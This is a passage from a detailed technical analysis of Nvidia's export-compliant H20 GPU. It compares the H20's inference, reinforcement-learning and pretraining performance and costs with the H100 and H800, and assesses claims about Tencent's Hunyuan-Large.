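The H20's NVLink runs at the full 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's 400, because the 2023 rule no longer covered link speed. For the network between servers, Zhang and colleagues list four 400-gigabit cards in an H20 server and eight in an H800 server. The export rule did not require this reduction, but an H20 server may not need eight cards because its chips do so much less arithmetic.

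The table gives each chip's roofline corner at 16 bits, which shows the effect of the trade-off. It also gives the shortest possible times for Llama 3 8B to prefill a 4,096-token prompt and to produce one token for a single request.

| | H100 | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofline corner (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 | 138 | 322 |
| Prefill | 66 ms | 443 ms | 548 ms | 679 ms |
| One decode step | 4.8 ms | 4.0 ms | 18.5 ms | 53 ms |

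The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at prefill but slightly faster at decode. Patel and colleagues were referring to decode when they wrote that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference, a figure close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth. The H20's lead shrinks or disappears when batches are large enough that arithmetic limits speed. This happens at much smaller batch sizes on the H20 than on the H100, because the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 operations per byte of memory traffic.

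The three compliant chips are fairly similar when measured against the export thresholds, since the L2 has 65% of the H20's TPP, and they are also similar at prefill. But the L2 takes 13 times as long as the H20 to produce a token, because the L2's ordinary graphics memory has less than a tenth of the H20's bandwidth. TPP therefore greatly understates the H20's advantage for buyers who wanted to generate text.

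For work that depends on arithmetic, a buyer can make up for the H20's low speed by using more chips. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. Together they draw up to about 2,700 W, compared with 700 W for the H100, but they also have 640 GB of memory.

### Errors about the H20

The H20 has NVLink, though some accounts say it doesn't. They may be confusing it with the L20 and L2, which have none. Export limits don't explain its absence from those two cards, because Nvidia removed NVLink from the whole Ada generation, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA details AD102, AD103, AD104 GPU specs* reports. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist as saying that Nvidia cut the H20's NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s, but 400 GB/s is the H800's figure. Zhang and colleagues list 900 GB/s for the H20, and *AReaL-Hex* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on H20s and H800s, gives the equivalent figure of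 450 GB/s in each direction.

The H20 can still do 8-bit arithmetic, although the same columnist wrote that Nvidia had removed its transformer engine, the feature Nvidia introduced with the H100 for that purpose. Ant Group's engineers use the H20's 8-bit matrix instructions to run DeepSeek-R1.

A more misleading claim, from the headline of Mujtaba's article, is that the H20 is only 28% slower than the H100. It rests on one result from Geekbench 6, a general-purpose benchmark. In the program's OpenCL test, the H20 scored 248,992 points and an H100 with 132 cores scored 352,212, a difference of about 29%. The H20 was only 12% behind a version of the H100 with 114 cores, which scored 281,868. Mujtaba does warn that this is "a single synthetic test", and the article also lists the H20's 148 TFLOPS.

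The score is a poor measure of AI performance. OpenCL programs normally run on a GPU's general arithmetic units, not on the matrix units that do most of a language model's arithmetic. Nvidia cut the number of cores by 41% but the matrix speed by 85%, and a test that doesn't use the matrix units misses most of the loss in matrix speed.

The opposite error makes the H20 look half as fast as it is. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares the H20's 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits with 1,979 for the H100, which would give the H20 7.5% of the H100's speed. But the H100 figure assumes sparsity and the H20 figure does not. Using dense speeds for both, the H20 has 15% of the H100's speed.

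## The H20 in inference: when it matches the H100 and when it falls behind

Patel and colleagues' claim that the H20 is over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference later became an argument for banning the chip. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, puts the H20's advantage at 20% more tokens per second and 25% less delay between tokens, but only "at low batch sizes". The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* gives the 20% figure for inference in general. But the H20 can be 20% faster than the H100 or nearly seven times slower, depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip serves at once.

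### The effect of batch size

Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which occupy 70 GB, and ignore the key-value cache for now. With two operations per weight for each request, a decode step for a batch of B requests takes the longer of these two times:

reading time = 70 GB / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × 70 billion × B / arithmetic speed

With a single request, reading from memory takes longer than computing, at 17.5 ms on the H20 and 20.9 ms on the H100. The H20 is therefore 19% faster, entirely because of its higher memory bandwidth.

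Arithmetic becomes the limit when the two times are equal:

B = arithmetic speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

At 8-bit speeds, this gives 296 / (2 × 4.0) = 37 requests for the H20 and 1,979 / (2 × 3.35) = 295 for the H100. Between 37 and 295 requests, each extra request lengthens the step on the H20 but not on the H100. The two chips take the same time per step at 44 requests.

| Requests in the batch | H20 step | H100 step | Faster chip |
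|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | H20, by 1.2 times |
| 32 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | H20, by 1.2 times |
| 64 | 30 ms | 20.9 ms | H100, by 1.4 times |
| 128 | 61 ms | 20.9 ms | H100, by 2.9 times |
| 256 | 121 ms | 20.9 ms | H100, by 5.8 times |
| 512 | 242 ms | 36 ms | H100, by 6.7 times |

(A single chip has no room for the caches of 256 requests next to 70 GB of weights. But if several chips share the model and communication takes no time, the ratios stay the same.)

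Prefill behaves like a very large batch. Prefilling an 8,000-token prompt takes 2 × 70 billion × 8,000 operations, which require 3.8 seconds on the H20 and 0.57 seconds on the H100.

Tests at different clock speeds support this account, since lowering the clock of a chip's cores slows its arithmetic but not its memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports such tests on an H200. When the chip handled one request at a time, memory limited the speed of the matrix multiplications in decode at every clock speed, while those in prefill slowed at lower clock speeds.

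Direct comparisons between a single H20 and a single H100 are scarce. The technology site BestHub reports one, but at second hand, so it deserves little weight. In that test, an H20 ran Llama 2 13B 1.1 times as fast as an H100 with a batch of 16, averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length. This fits the calculation, because 16 requests is well below 37 and slow prefill would reduce the 19% lead.

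### Why DeepSeek-V3 suits the H800 and Qwen3 suits the H20

The example left out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones in the cache. Models differ widely in how much arithmetic this step requires for each byte of cache read, so the best chip for one model can be a poor choice for another.

In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), the Chinese AI developer StepFun calculated ideal decoding costs for several models on four chips, including the H20 and the H800. It assumed cloud prices of $0.80 an hour for the H20 and $2 for the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100. Dividing these prices by each chip's peak speeds gives the cost of arithmetic and of memory access.

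| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| A billion billion 8-bit operations | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| Reading a million gigabytes from memory | $0.17 | $0.06 |

Arithmetic costs 2.7 times as much on the H20 as on the H800, but reading from memory costs only a third as much. For attention, StepFun counts whichever is more expensive, the arithmetic or the reading of the cache. It then adds the arithmetic for the rest of the model, on the assumption that batches are large enough to make the cost of reading the weights negligible. These are the resulting costs per million output tokens, with 8-bit numbers:

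| | Operations per byte of cache | H800, 8,000 tokens of context | H20, 8,000 tokens | H800, 32,000 tokens | H20, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | $0.068 | $0.164 | $0.211 | $0.496 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | $0.143 | $0.075 | $0.535 | $0.206 |
| Step-3 | 128 | $0.063 | $0.080 | $0.191 | $0.154 |

DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache into a form that all 128 attention heads share, so the chip performs 512 operations for each byte it reads. In 8-bit arithmetic, reading and computing take equal time at 591 operations per byte on the H800 and at 74 on the H20. DeepSeek's attention is therefore nearly balanced on the H800 but limited by arithmetic on the H20. With 8,000 tokens of context, reading costs $0.048 on the H800 and arithmetic costs $0.041. On the H20, reading costs $0.016 and arithmetic costs $0.110.

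Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, is the opposite case. Its cache is 2.7 times as large as DeepSeek's, and only 16 heads share each part of it, so each byte read feeds 32 operations. That is too few for arithmetic to be the limit on either chip, so the cost of attention depends on reading the cache, which comes to $0.131 on the H800 and $0.044 on the H20. A buyer of the H800 would be paying for arithmetic units that are idle for most of the attention step.

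Most of the H20's advantage with Qwen3 comes from its lower price, since it reads memory only 19% faster than the H800. If an H20 costs 40% as much as an H100, it also produces cheaper tokens with the 70-billion-weight model at batch sizes up to about 110, although it is slower than the H100 from 44 onwards.

### Measured attention speeds and the padding problem

StepFun's cost estimates assume that both chips run at their theoretical peak. When the company timed single attention layers on real chips, the H20 was slower than the H800 for all three models, including Qwen3. The tests used four chips and 256 requests, with 16-bit attention, and gave these times in microseconds:

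| | H800, 8,000 tokens | H20, 8,000 tokens | H800, 32,000 tokens | H20, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 372 | 1,252 | 1,125 | 4,817 |
| Qwen3 235B | 382 | 812 | 1,391 | 3,042 |
| Step-3 | 281 | 438 | 791 | 1,452 |

The DeepSeek-V3 result agrees with the theory, but the Qwen3 result does not. At 32,000 tokens, each chip must read about 4.3 GB of cache, which should take about 1,100 microseconds on the H20 and 1,300 on the H800. The H800 came close to its predicted time, but the H20 took nearly three times as long.

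A likely cause is padding. Hopper's matrix instruction always works on blocks of 64 rows. If a program supplies only 16, the chip fills the other 48 with padding and does the arithmetic for them too. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) identifies the 64-row block as a limit on small-batch decode on the H100 as well. Qwen3 has 16 heads for each part of its cache, so padding could quadruple the arithmetic. The padded arithmetic would take at least 1,900 microseconds on the H20. On the H800 it would take about 300, and could finish while the chip was still reading the cache.

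Dege and colleagues found the same problem when they ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, on one server with eight H20s. Splitting the model's 128 heads among eight chips leaves 16 for each, so at most a quarter of the attention arithmetic is useful.

Dege and colleagues addressed this by transposing the multiplication. Normally the heads supply the rows and the cached tokens supply the columns. After the swap, thousands of cached tokens fill the 64-row blocks and the 16 heads become columns, which the instruction accepts in multiples of eight. The program transposes the result back once at the end. With 16 requests and 64,000 tokens of context, useful speed rose from 32 to 89 TFLOPS, out of a 16-bit peak of 148.

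StepFun's count of operations helps to explain the size of this gain. At 16 bits, DeepSeek's attention needs 256 operations per byte with all 128 heads and 32 with 16 heads. The H20 is limited by memory bandwidth below 37 operations per byte and by arithmetic above it. Padding raises the 16-head figure from 32 to 128. Before the change, the H20 was doing about 128 TFLOPS, close to its peak, but only 32 TFLOPS of that was useful work and the rest was padding. Afterwards, it did 89 TFLOPS at 32 operations per byte, which means it read about 2.8 TB/s, or 70% of its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic doesn't become the main limit on an H100 until 295 operations per byte, so it could do the padded arithmetic and still be limited by memory bandwidth.

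The gain for a whole decode step is smaller. Dege and colleagues report that attention takes about 30% of the step's time with 16 requests and 16,000 tokens of context. At that length, their change raised attention speed from 27 to 61 TFLOPS, which would shorten the full step by about 17%.

### DeepSeek-R1 in production

Ant Group's results with DeepSeek-R1 better show what a large operator gets from the H20. Zhang and colleagues ran each prefill copy of the model on one eight-chip server and each decode copy on two. They kept these groups of chips small partly because H20 servers have fast NVLink but only four network cards. With 32 requests per chip, a 16-chip group produced 675 tokens per second per chip, while a 32-chip group produced 585 because more of the traffic had to leave the server.

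For comparison, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports results on 96 H100s, and DeepSeek has published figures for its own H800s.

| Tokens per second per chip | H20, Ant Group | H100, LMSYS | H800, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 2,060 | 6,540 | 4,026 |
| Decode | 675 | 2,790 | 1,850 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reached 32% of the H100's rate in prefill and 24% in decode. Some of the test conditions favour the H100 and others favour the H20. LMSYS used prompts of 2,000 tokens, half the length of Ant Group's, which made the H100's work easier. Ant Group used speculative decoding, which raised the H20's output. DeepSeek's figure is an average over sustained operation.

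The H20 also came closer to its theoretical peak than the H100 did. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so processing 2,060 tokens per second takes about 152 trillion operations per second, or 52% of the H20's 8-bit peak. The same calculation gives 24% for the H100. Slower arithmetic takes up more of the total time, so delays from communication and memory matter less.

Mixture-of-experts models add to this effect because they are hard to batch efficiently. By StepFun's formula, DeepSeek-V3 needs a batch of about 8,400 tokens to keep an H800's arithmetic units busy, but only about 1,050 to keep an H20's busy. The network between servers cannot deliver 8,400 tokens to an H800 in time, and StepFun estimates that this could double or triple the H800's cost for the expert layers in the worst case.

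In practice, the H20's cost disadvantage with DeepSeek's models is smaller than StepFun's cost table suggests. At $0.80 an hour, an H20 running at Ant Group's 675 tokens per second costs $0.33 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's H800s cost $0.30 at $2 an hour, or $0.24 at a peak rate of 2,324 tokens per second that DeepSeek measured separately. That makes the H20 10 to 40% more expensive, compared with about 140% under StepFun's ideal costs.

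Limits on the time per token affect the H20 more than cost does. Ant Group sells three levels of service, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 ms per token. To meet them, it runs 48, 32 and 12 requests per chip, which yields 714, 675 and 423 tokens per second, respectively. Quadrupling the requests from 12 to 48 therefore raises output by only 69%. Zhang and colleagues also report that H20s miss their speed targets with batches of 64 or 128, the sizes at which one common method of overlapping communication with computation starts to help.

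### Longer contexts

With grouped-query attention, which Qwen3 and Llama 3 use, longer contexts favour the H20 because the chip spends more of each step reading the cache. Suppose eight chips share the 70-billion-weight model, which has the attention design of Llama 3 70B and a 16-bit cache, and the operator fills all remaining memory with requests. The chips must finish a layer's attention before starting the next multiplication, so the time for attention adds to the time for the rest of the model. The best possible output, ignoring communication and padding, is as follows.

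| Context per request | Requests, H100 | Requests, H20 | Tokens per second, H100 | Tokens per second, H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 424 | 520 | 17,000 | 9,900 |
| 32,768 | 53 | 65 | 2,220 | 2,530 |
| 131,072 | 13 | 16 | 555 | 676 |

The H20s produce 42% less output than the H100s at the shortest context and 22% more at the longest, where they lead because they have more memory. Both chips take about 24 ms to read their entire memory once, but the H20 can fit more requests in its memory.

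Memory capacity matters even more if the model has to fit on one chip. The weights leave 10 GB free on an H100, enough for 7 requests with 4,096 tokens of context each, and 26 GB on an H20, enough for 19. A decode step again takes about 24 ms on either chip, so the H20 produces 2.7 times as many tokens in the same time.

DeepSeek-V3's attention is an exception. On the H20, arithmetic limits it at any context length, because a longer context increases arithmetic and cache reading in the same proportion. This contradicts Somala's expectation that very long contexts will be memory-bound, and so help weaker chips, even with DeepSeek's compressed cache. In StepFun's timings, the H20 took 3.4 times as long as the H800 at 8,000 tokens and 4.3 times as long at 32,000.

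Newer models may change this again. In August 2026, LMSYS published measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, running on H20s with 141 GB of memory. With eight requests per chip, output fell 27%, from 418 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context to 303 at 512,000. At a million tokens, each chip had room for only four requests.

Prefill at these lengths takes a lot of hardware. In the same tests, a million-token prompt took 79 seconds on two servers of 96 GB H20s and 44 seconds on four.

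### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long outputs, which shifts work from prefill to decode. In the 70-billion-weight example, the H20 takes 3.2 seconds longer than the H100 to process an 8,000-token prompt, but then generates each token about 3.5 ms faster. For a single request, it catches up after roughly 900 tokens.

The H20 takes much longer to catch up when it serves requests in batches. If a chip serves 32 requests together, it has to process 32 prompts, but all 32 requests share each faster decode step. The H20 comes out ahead only if the answers average about 10,000 tokens, even allowing for the time it saves in reading the caches. Some reasoning tasks produce answers that long, but ordinary chat rarely does. An operator can avoid the problem by leaving prefill to chips with faster arithmetic and using H20s only for decode.

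### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. When several predictions are right, the chip produces several tokens while reading the main model's weights only once. The method uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it works best with small batches.

The H20 has less spare arithmetic capacity than the H100. Checking four tokens per request takes as much arithmetic as a batch four times as large, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 9 requests instead of 37, and the H100 at about 74 instead of 295. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-R1, lengthening the draft from two tokens to four raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request. With 32 requests per chip, it lowered output from 675 to 554 tokens per second because the chip used scarce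 arithmetic capacity to check guesses that turned out to be wrong.

For a single user, speculative decoding can bring the H20 closer to much newer hardware than its specifications suggest. On two servers of H20s, LMSYS raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output for one request from about 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. A single server, which avoids the delay of passing data between two, reached 271 at best. The best published result for Nvidia's B300 was 384, or 42% more, although the B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and about 46 times its arithmetic speed in the formats used. These conditions were the most favourable for the H20, because the servers handled only one request and ran software that LMSYS and Ant Group had tuned for the chip.

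### Pairing the H20 with other chips

Attention and the rest of the model need different resources even within a decode step, so an operator can also split each layer between two kinds of chip. In *Efficient Heterogeneous Large Language Model Decoding with Model-Attention Disaggregation*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) stored the caches and computed attention on H20s, and did all the other multiplications on H100s. Moving the caches off the H100s made room for batches 2.4 times as large on average, which used more of the H100s' arithmetic capacity.

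Chen and colleagues compared a mixed system of two H100s and four H20s with four H100s running vLLM, a widely used serving program. They also compared a smaller pair of systems in the same proportions. Costs within each pair were similar, with the larger mixed system at $40.64 an hour and the four H100s at $44.24. Across three Llama models and four records of real request lengths, the mixed systems generated 16 to 90% more tokens per second, but each token took longer to arrive. The tests covered only decode.

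The chips exchange data at every layer, so the network could easily have cancelled out the gain. For Llama 3 70B, Chen and colleagues calculated that batches of up to 300 need at most 30 GB/s to keep communication from adding more than 20% to the step time, and one 400-gigabit network card provides 50 GB/s. They still had to write their own communication software, which halved the round-trip time between servers to 33 microseconds.

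*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) paired the H20 with the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia card with more than twice the H20's arithmetic speed but about a fifth of its memory bandwidth. The H20s handled attention and the L40S cards handled the experts. Several small batches moved between the two groups to keep both in use. For the same hardware cost, this produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as H20s alone running TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software.

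Some of that gain came from the software. Even on a cluster with only one type of chip, the same system produced 1.28 to 1.90 times as many tokens per chip as TensorRT-LLM, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues also allowed 150 ms per token, which StepFun considers too slow for chatbots. StepFun's calculation, with a limit of 50 ms, gives a smaller advantage. For Step-3 at 8,000 tokens of context, running attention on H20s and experts on H800s would cost $0.055 per million tokens, compared with $0.063 on H800s alone.

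All these cost comparisons depend on the H20's price relative to the faster chips. Zhu and colleagues put the H800's purchase price at 5.28 times the L20's and the H20's at 1.85 times, so the H800 costs 2.9 times as much as the H20. *AReaL-Hex* mistakenly repeats these figures as rents of $5.28 and $1.85 an hour, which affects dollar amounts but not the ratio between the chips. StepFun's rents give a ratio of 2.5. Chen and colleagues put the H100 at 2.4 times the price of the H20, although they had to estimate the H20's rent because cloud providers did not readily offer the chip.

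## The H20 in training and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines generating rollouts, which the H20 does well, with adjusting the weights, which it does badly. Pretraining consists almost entirely of adjusting the weights. Three studies from 2025, each involving researchers from Chinese AI companies, compare the H20 with the H800 in reinforcement learning. The evidence on pretraining comes mainly from one disputed case, Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large.

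### Three clusters for the same money

*AReaL-Hex*, by researchers at two universities and Ant Group, compares 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixed cluster with 24 of each. At the study's prices, an H800 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20, so the costs of the three setups are within about 5% of one another. The models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, and the task was mathematical reasoning. Generation and training ran at the same time on separate chips, so the slower of the two limited the overall speed.

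The study gives the cost of each kind of work on each chip, here in thousandths of a dollar.

| Model | Generation, H800 | Generation, H20 | Training, H800 | Training, H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.58 | 2.06 | 1.66 | 5.16 |
| 7 billion | 11.4 | 4.15 | 3.05 | 9.51 |
| 14 billion | 34.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 |

(The original table labels these as costs per token, which can't be right. In another test, 24 H800s costing $126.72 an hour trained the smallest model at 18,400 tokens per second, or about $2 per million tokens. The ratios between the chips don't depend on the unit.)

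On average, a dollar bought 2.72 times as much generation on the H20 as on the H800, and 3.12 times as much training on the H800 as on the H20. The ratios hardly change with the size of the model. Removing the price difference gives the speed of one H20 relative to one H800:

generation: 2.72 × 1.85 / 5.28 ≈ 0.95

training: (1 / 3.12) × 1.85 / 5.28 ≈ 0.11

An H20 therefore generated rollouts at about 95% of an H800's speed and trained at about one ninth.

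The H20 was the better buy for generation only because it was cheaper. At equal prices, the H800 would have been the better buy for both generation and training. At StepFun's rental prices, where the H800 costs 2.5 times as much, the H20's advantage in generation falls to a factor of 2.4 and the H800's advantage in training rises to a factor of 3.6.

The H20 didn't generate faster than the H800, even though it has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H800 module. A likely reason is that rollouts come in large batches, and above about 44 requests per chip the H20's slow arithmetic outweighs its faster memory. The H20's result would be harder to explain if the H800s were PCIe cards, which have only half its bandwidth. *AReaL-Hex* lists the PCIe card's figures, 756 TFLOPS and 2 TB/s, but these may come from the wrong specification.

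### Training across many slower chips

The H800 has 6.7 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed as a module and 5.1 times as a card. In training, the H800 was measured to be about nine times as fast, so the H20 did worse than either peak figure would suggest.

The links inside the server can't be the cause, because the H20's NVLink is more than twice as fast as the H800's. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing one layer, H20s take 22.3 ms for the arithmetic and another 1.0 ms for communication. H800s take 5.7 ms for both, without overlap. The H20s take only about four times as long because they spend so little of their time waiting for data.

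Trouble starts when the work no longer fits in one server. Matching the peak speed of eight H800s takes about 54 H20s, or seven servers. If each server trains on different text, the servers have to average their gradients at every update. For the 14-billion-weight model, the gradients occupy 28 GB at 16 bits, and the ring method gives these minimum times:

one server of H800s: 2 × 7/8 × 28 GB / 200 GB/s ≈ 0.25 s

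seven servers of H20s: 2 × 6/7 × 28 GB / 5 GB/s ≈ 9.6 s

The 5 GB/s is the network speed between servers in *AReaL-Hex*. Ten seconds is a small loss if each update covers many millions of tokens, but schemes that also spread the weights over several servers send far more data. *AReaL-Hex* reports "scalability issues" with large numbers of H20s and found that five H20s trained more slowly than one H800.

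This network was unusually slow. Each server in DeepSeek's H800 cluster could send about 400 GB/s to the others, 80 times as much. The figure of one ninth therefore probably understates what H20s could do on a network built for training. Even so, peak speeds don't simply add up when a developer replaces a few fast chips with many slow ones.

### Mixed clusters

*AReaL-Hex* reports that a cluster of 24 H800s and 24 H20s finished between 1.49 and 2.67 times as fast as two clusters that each used only one kind of chip.

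The cost table implies that about 25 of the 32 H800s should generate and 7 should train, while about 26 of the 88 H20s should generate and 62 should train. With those splits, both clusters should take about the same time, and the mixed cluster should be about 1.5 times as fast as either. That matches the lower end of the reported range but not the upper end.

In the study's main tests, which also held budgets equal, the mixed cluster was 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. An all-H20 cluster therefore took about 1.5 times as long as an all-H800 cluster on the largest model and 2.1 times as long on the middle one. This is probably because training slowed further when it had to run on about 60 H20s.

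After adjusting for price, an H20 in an all-H20 cluster did only 17 to 23% of an H800's work over the whole job. It did far more in a mixed cluster. In another test, a mixed cluster of 32 chips roughly matched the speed of 24 H800s, at $86.64 an hour instead of $126.72. Those prices imply that the mixed cluster had 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s and each did about two thirds of an H800's work.

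According to the cost table, generation takes up more than three quarters of the chip time in an all-H800 cluster. A Chinese developer that bought H800s before October 2023 and could not buy more can move much of that work to H20s, freeing the H800s for training.

*AReaL-Hex* describes H20s as generating and H800s as training, but the scheduling software also allows H800s to generate. With a strict split, 24 H20s would generate only about as fast as 23 H800s, which is slower than the 25 H800s that would generate in the all-H800 cluster. By the study's own costs, about 13 of the mixed cluster's 24 H800s would also have to generate to make it 1.5 times as fast.

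Splitting the job adds transfer time, because the training chips must regularly send new weights to the generating chips. With only 1.5 GB/s between the two groups, these transfers took 113 seconds per update for the largest model and an average of 13.5% of total run time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone.

A faster connection removes most of that delay. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept training on H800s and moved generation to 32 H20s in another data center, connected by a dedicated 10 GB/s link. They estimate that sending even a 72-billion-weight model would take less than 2% of each round. In their test with a 7-billion-weight model, the mixed system processed 1.23 to 1.31 times as many samples as H800s alone for the same hardware cost. This is close to the 1.31-fold gain in *AReaL-Hex* for a model of that size, although the two teams used different software and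 training algorithms.

Zhong and colleagues also explain why it makes sense to choose chips separately for each stage. Adding chips speeds up training a good deal but soon stops speeding up generation, because each answer still comes out one token at a time and, beyond a single server, extra chips mostly hold extra copies of the model. Some answers are much longer than the rest, up to 20,000 tokens in the paper's data, so by the end of a round only a few are still being generated. The batch is then small, which favours the H20.

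Longer answers make the mismatch worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to reason at greater length, which enlarges the key-value cache, so fewer requests fit in memory at once. Zhong and colleagues found that generation time grows faster than training time as a result. The H20's 96 GB of memory delays this problem a little.

The choice of training algorithm can add work that depends on arithmetic speed, where the H20 is weak. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the six tasks of PPO, a widely used method. One is generation, two are training, and the other three score the finished text with separate models. Scoring processes all the tokens of an answer together, as prefill does, so it also depends on arithmetic speed.

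As a rough count, if all the models are the same size and a simple program checks the answers, PPO needs 2 operations per weight and token for generation, 4 for scoring and 12 for training. This includes the work for a second model, the critic, which PPO trains to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO, the method in *AReaL-Hex*, has no critic and needs at most 2 operations for generation, 2 for scoring and 6 for training. PPO therefore has twice as much of the work that suits the H800.

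### Agents that take many turns

The tests in *AReaL-Hex* used mathematical problems, where the model reads a short question and writes a long answer. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents, which act, read the result and act again, often dozens of times, so the model has new text to prefill after each action.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of task with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. It compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total.

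| Task | Turns | Faster chips | Their time relative to the other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tools | fewer than 5 | six H20s | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| FrozenLake, a game | 20 to 100 | two H800s | as low as 0.53 |

The H20s were faster on mathematics, but the H800s were up to 1.9 times as fast on the game. The system kept the caches from earlier turns, so it did not reprocess the whole history each turn.

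Per chip, an H20 did 42 to 68% of an H800's work on mathematics and as little as 18% on the game. The 18% is close to the ratio of the chips' peak arithmetic speeds, since the H20's is 15% of the H800's. The mathematics figures are well below the 95% in *AReaL-Hex*, partly because splitting a small batch over more chips gains little. For example, if the time needed to read the model's weights limits the speed, six H20s take 84% as long to finish a step as two H800s, however the requests are divided. Each H20 then appears to do only 40% of an H800's work, even though it is slightly faster than an H800 at the same batch size.

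Agent training also leaves less work for H20s to take over. Gao and colleagues used 32 H800s to train the same model on software engineering tasks, which take 30 to 50 turns. Generation, including prefill, took 54% of each 366-second round, training took 23%, and preparing the agent's software environments took 15%.

The system therefore assigns hardware by task instead of sending all generation to H20s. H800s handle training and the rollouts that process a lot of input, H20s handle the rollouts that generate a lot of output, and CPUs run the environments. A developer with only H20s cannot divide the work this way, so the move from mathematical puzzles to agents makes its reinforcement learning more expensive relative to that of a competitor with H800s.

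### Hunyuan-Large and the argument about pretraining

In November 2024, the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion of its 389 billion weights for each token. Within weeks, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), all at the University of California, Berkeley, made it the main example in *Whack-a-Chip*, where they argued against hardware export controls.

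They say Tencent trained one of the best open models of its time on H20s, which it could buy legally. They cite the project's README, the document that introduces its code, as stating this explicitly. They argue that if good software can make up for a weaker chip, developers can get around a threshold such as TPP, and lowering it will only restart the cycle. They list techniques that reduce the hardware a model needs, including mixture-of-experts designs, 16-bit arithmetic and software that spreads a model over many chips. They also point out that the H20 has more memory than the usual H100, which matters because large models have to be split across chips.

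Gupta and colleagues also checked Tencent's code for signs of the hardware. It uses a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100 generation, and a way of moving data directly between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data-center products. These features rule out many chips, but not the A100, H100 or H800. They acknowledge that the code alone cannot narrow the list further, so the claim about the H20 depends on the README.

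The README offers much weaker support than they suggest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied it on 13 November 2024. In that copy, the section on training hardware is about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Tencent reports tests on H20s in which adjusting all the weights took at least 32 chips, while LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, took at least 8. Neither figure is for pretraining. The model's official page, Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, does not specify the training hardware.

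The fine-tuning setup also differs from a pretraining run. At 16 bits, the weights alone occupy 778 GB, slightly more than the 768 GB of memory on eight H20s, and Tencent moved some of the data to the servers' main memory in its tests. With eight chips, each LoRA step processed at most 16,384 tokens in about 35 seconds. That is under 470 tokens per second, or around a tenth of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

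Tencent may still have pretrained the model on H20s, but it had other chips. The same README lists both the H800 and the H20 as suitable for running the model, and Gupta and colleagues themselves found that Tencent had used A100s and H100s for other projects.

Even if they are right about the hardware, the example would only show that pretraining on H20s is possible, which the export thresholds never ruled out. The harder question is the cost, which depends on how many chips Tencent used and for how long. Neither the README's training section nor the model page gives those numbers.

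A rough estimate of the training cost on each chip assumes that a developer trains a model like Hunyuan-Large on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight, the model needs 312 billion operations per token. The developer is assumed to pay StepFun's rents of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. The H800s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, about what DeepSeek achieved. The H20s run at 50% of their peak in the favourable case and, in the unfavourable case, at one ninth of an H800's speed, a figure derived from *AReaL-Hex*.

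| | H800 | H20, favourable | H20, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.2 million | 11.7 million | 19.5 million |
| Time on 2,000 chips | 46 days | 244 days | 406 days |
| Rental cost | $4.4 million | $9.4 million | $15.6 million |

Pretraining on H20s would cost 2.1 to 3.6 times as much as on H800s. A company as rich as Tencent could easily afford that for a model of this size. Time is the bigger obstacle, unless the company has a very large number of chips. With 10,000 H20s, pretraining would take about seven weeks in the favourable case. A model that needs ten times as much arithmetic would take well over a year on the same chips.

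Gupta and colleagues are more optimistic about the H20, partly because they credit it with three quarters of the H100's performance. They take that figure from Mujtaba's article about the Geekbench result, which largely did not reflect the loss of matrix speed that matters most in pretraining.

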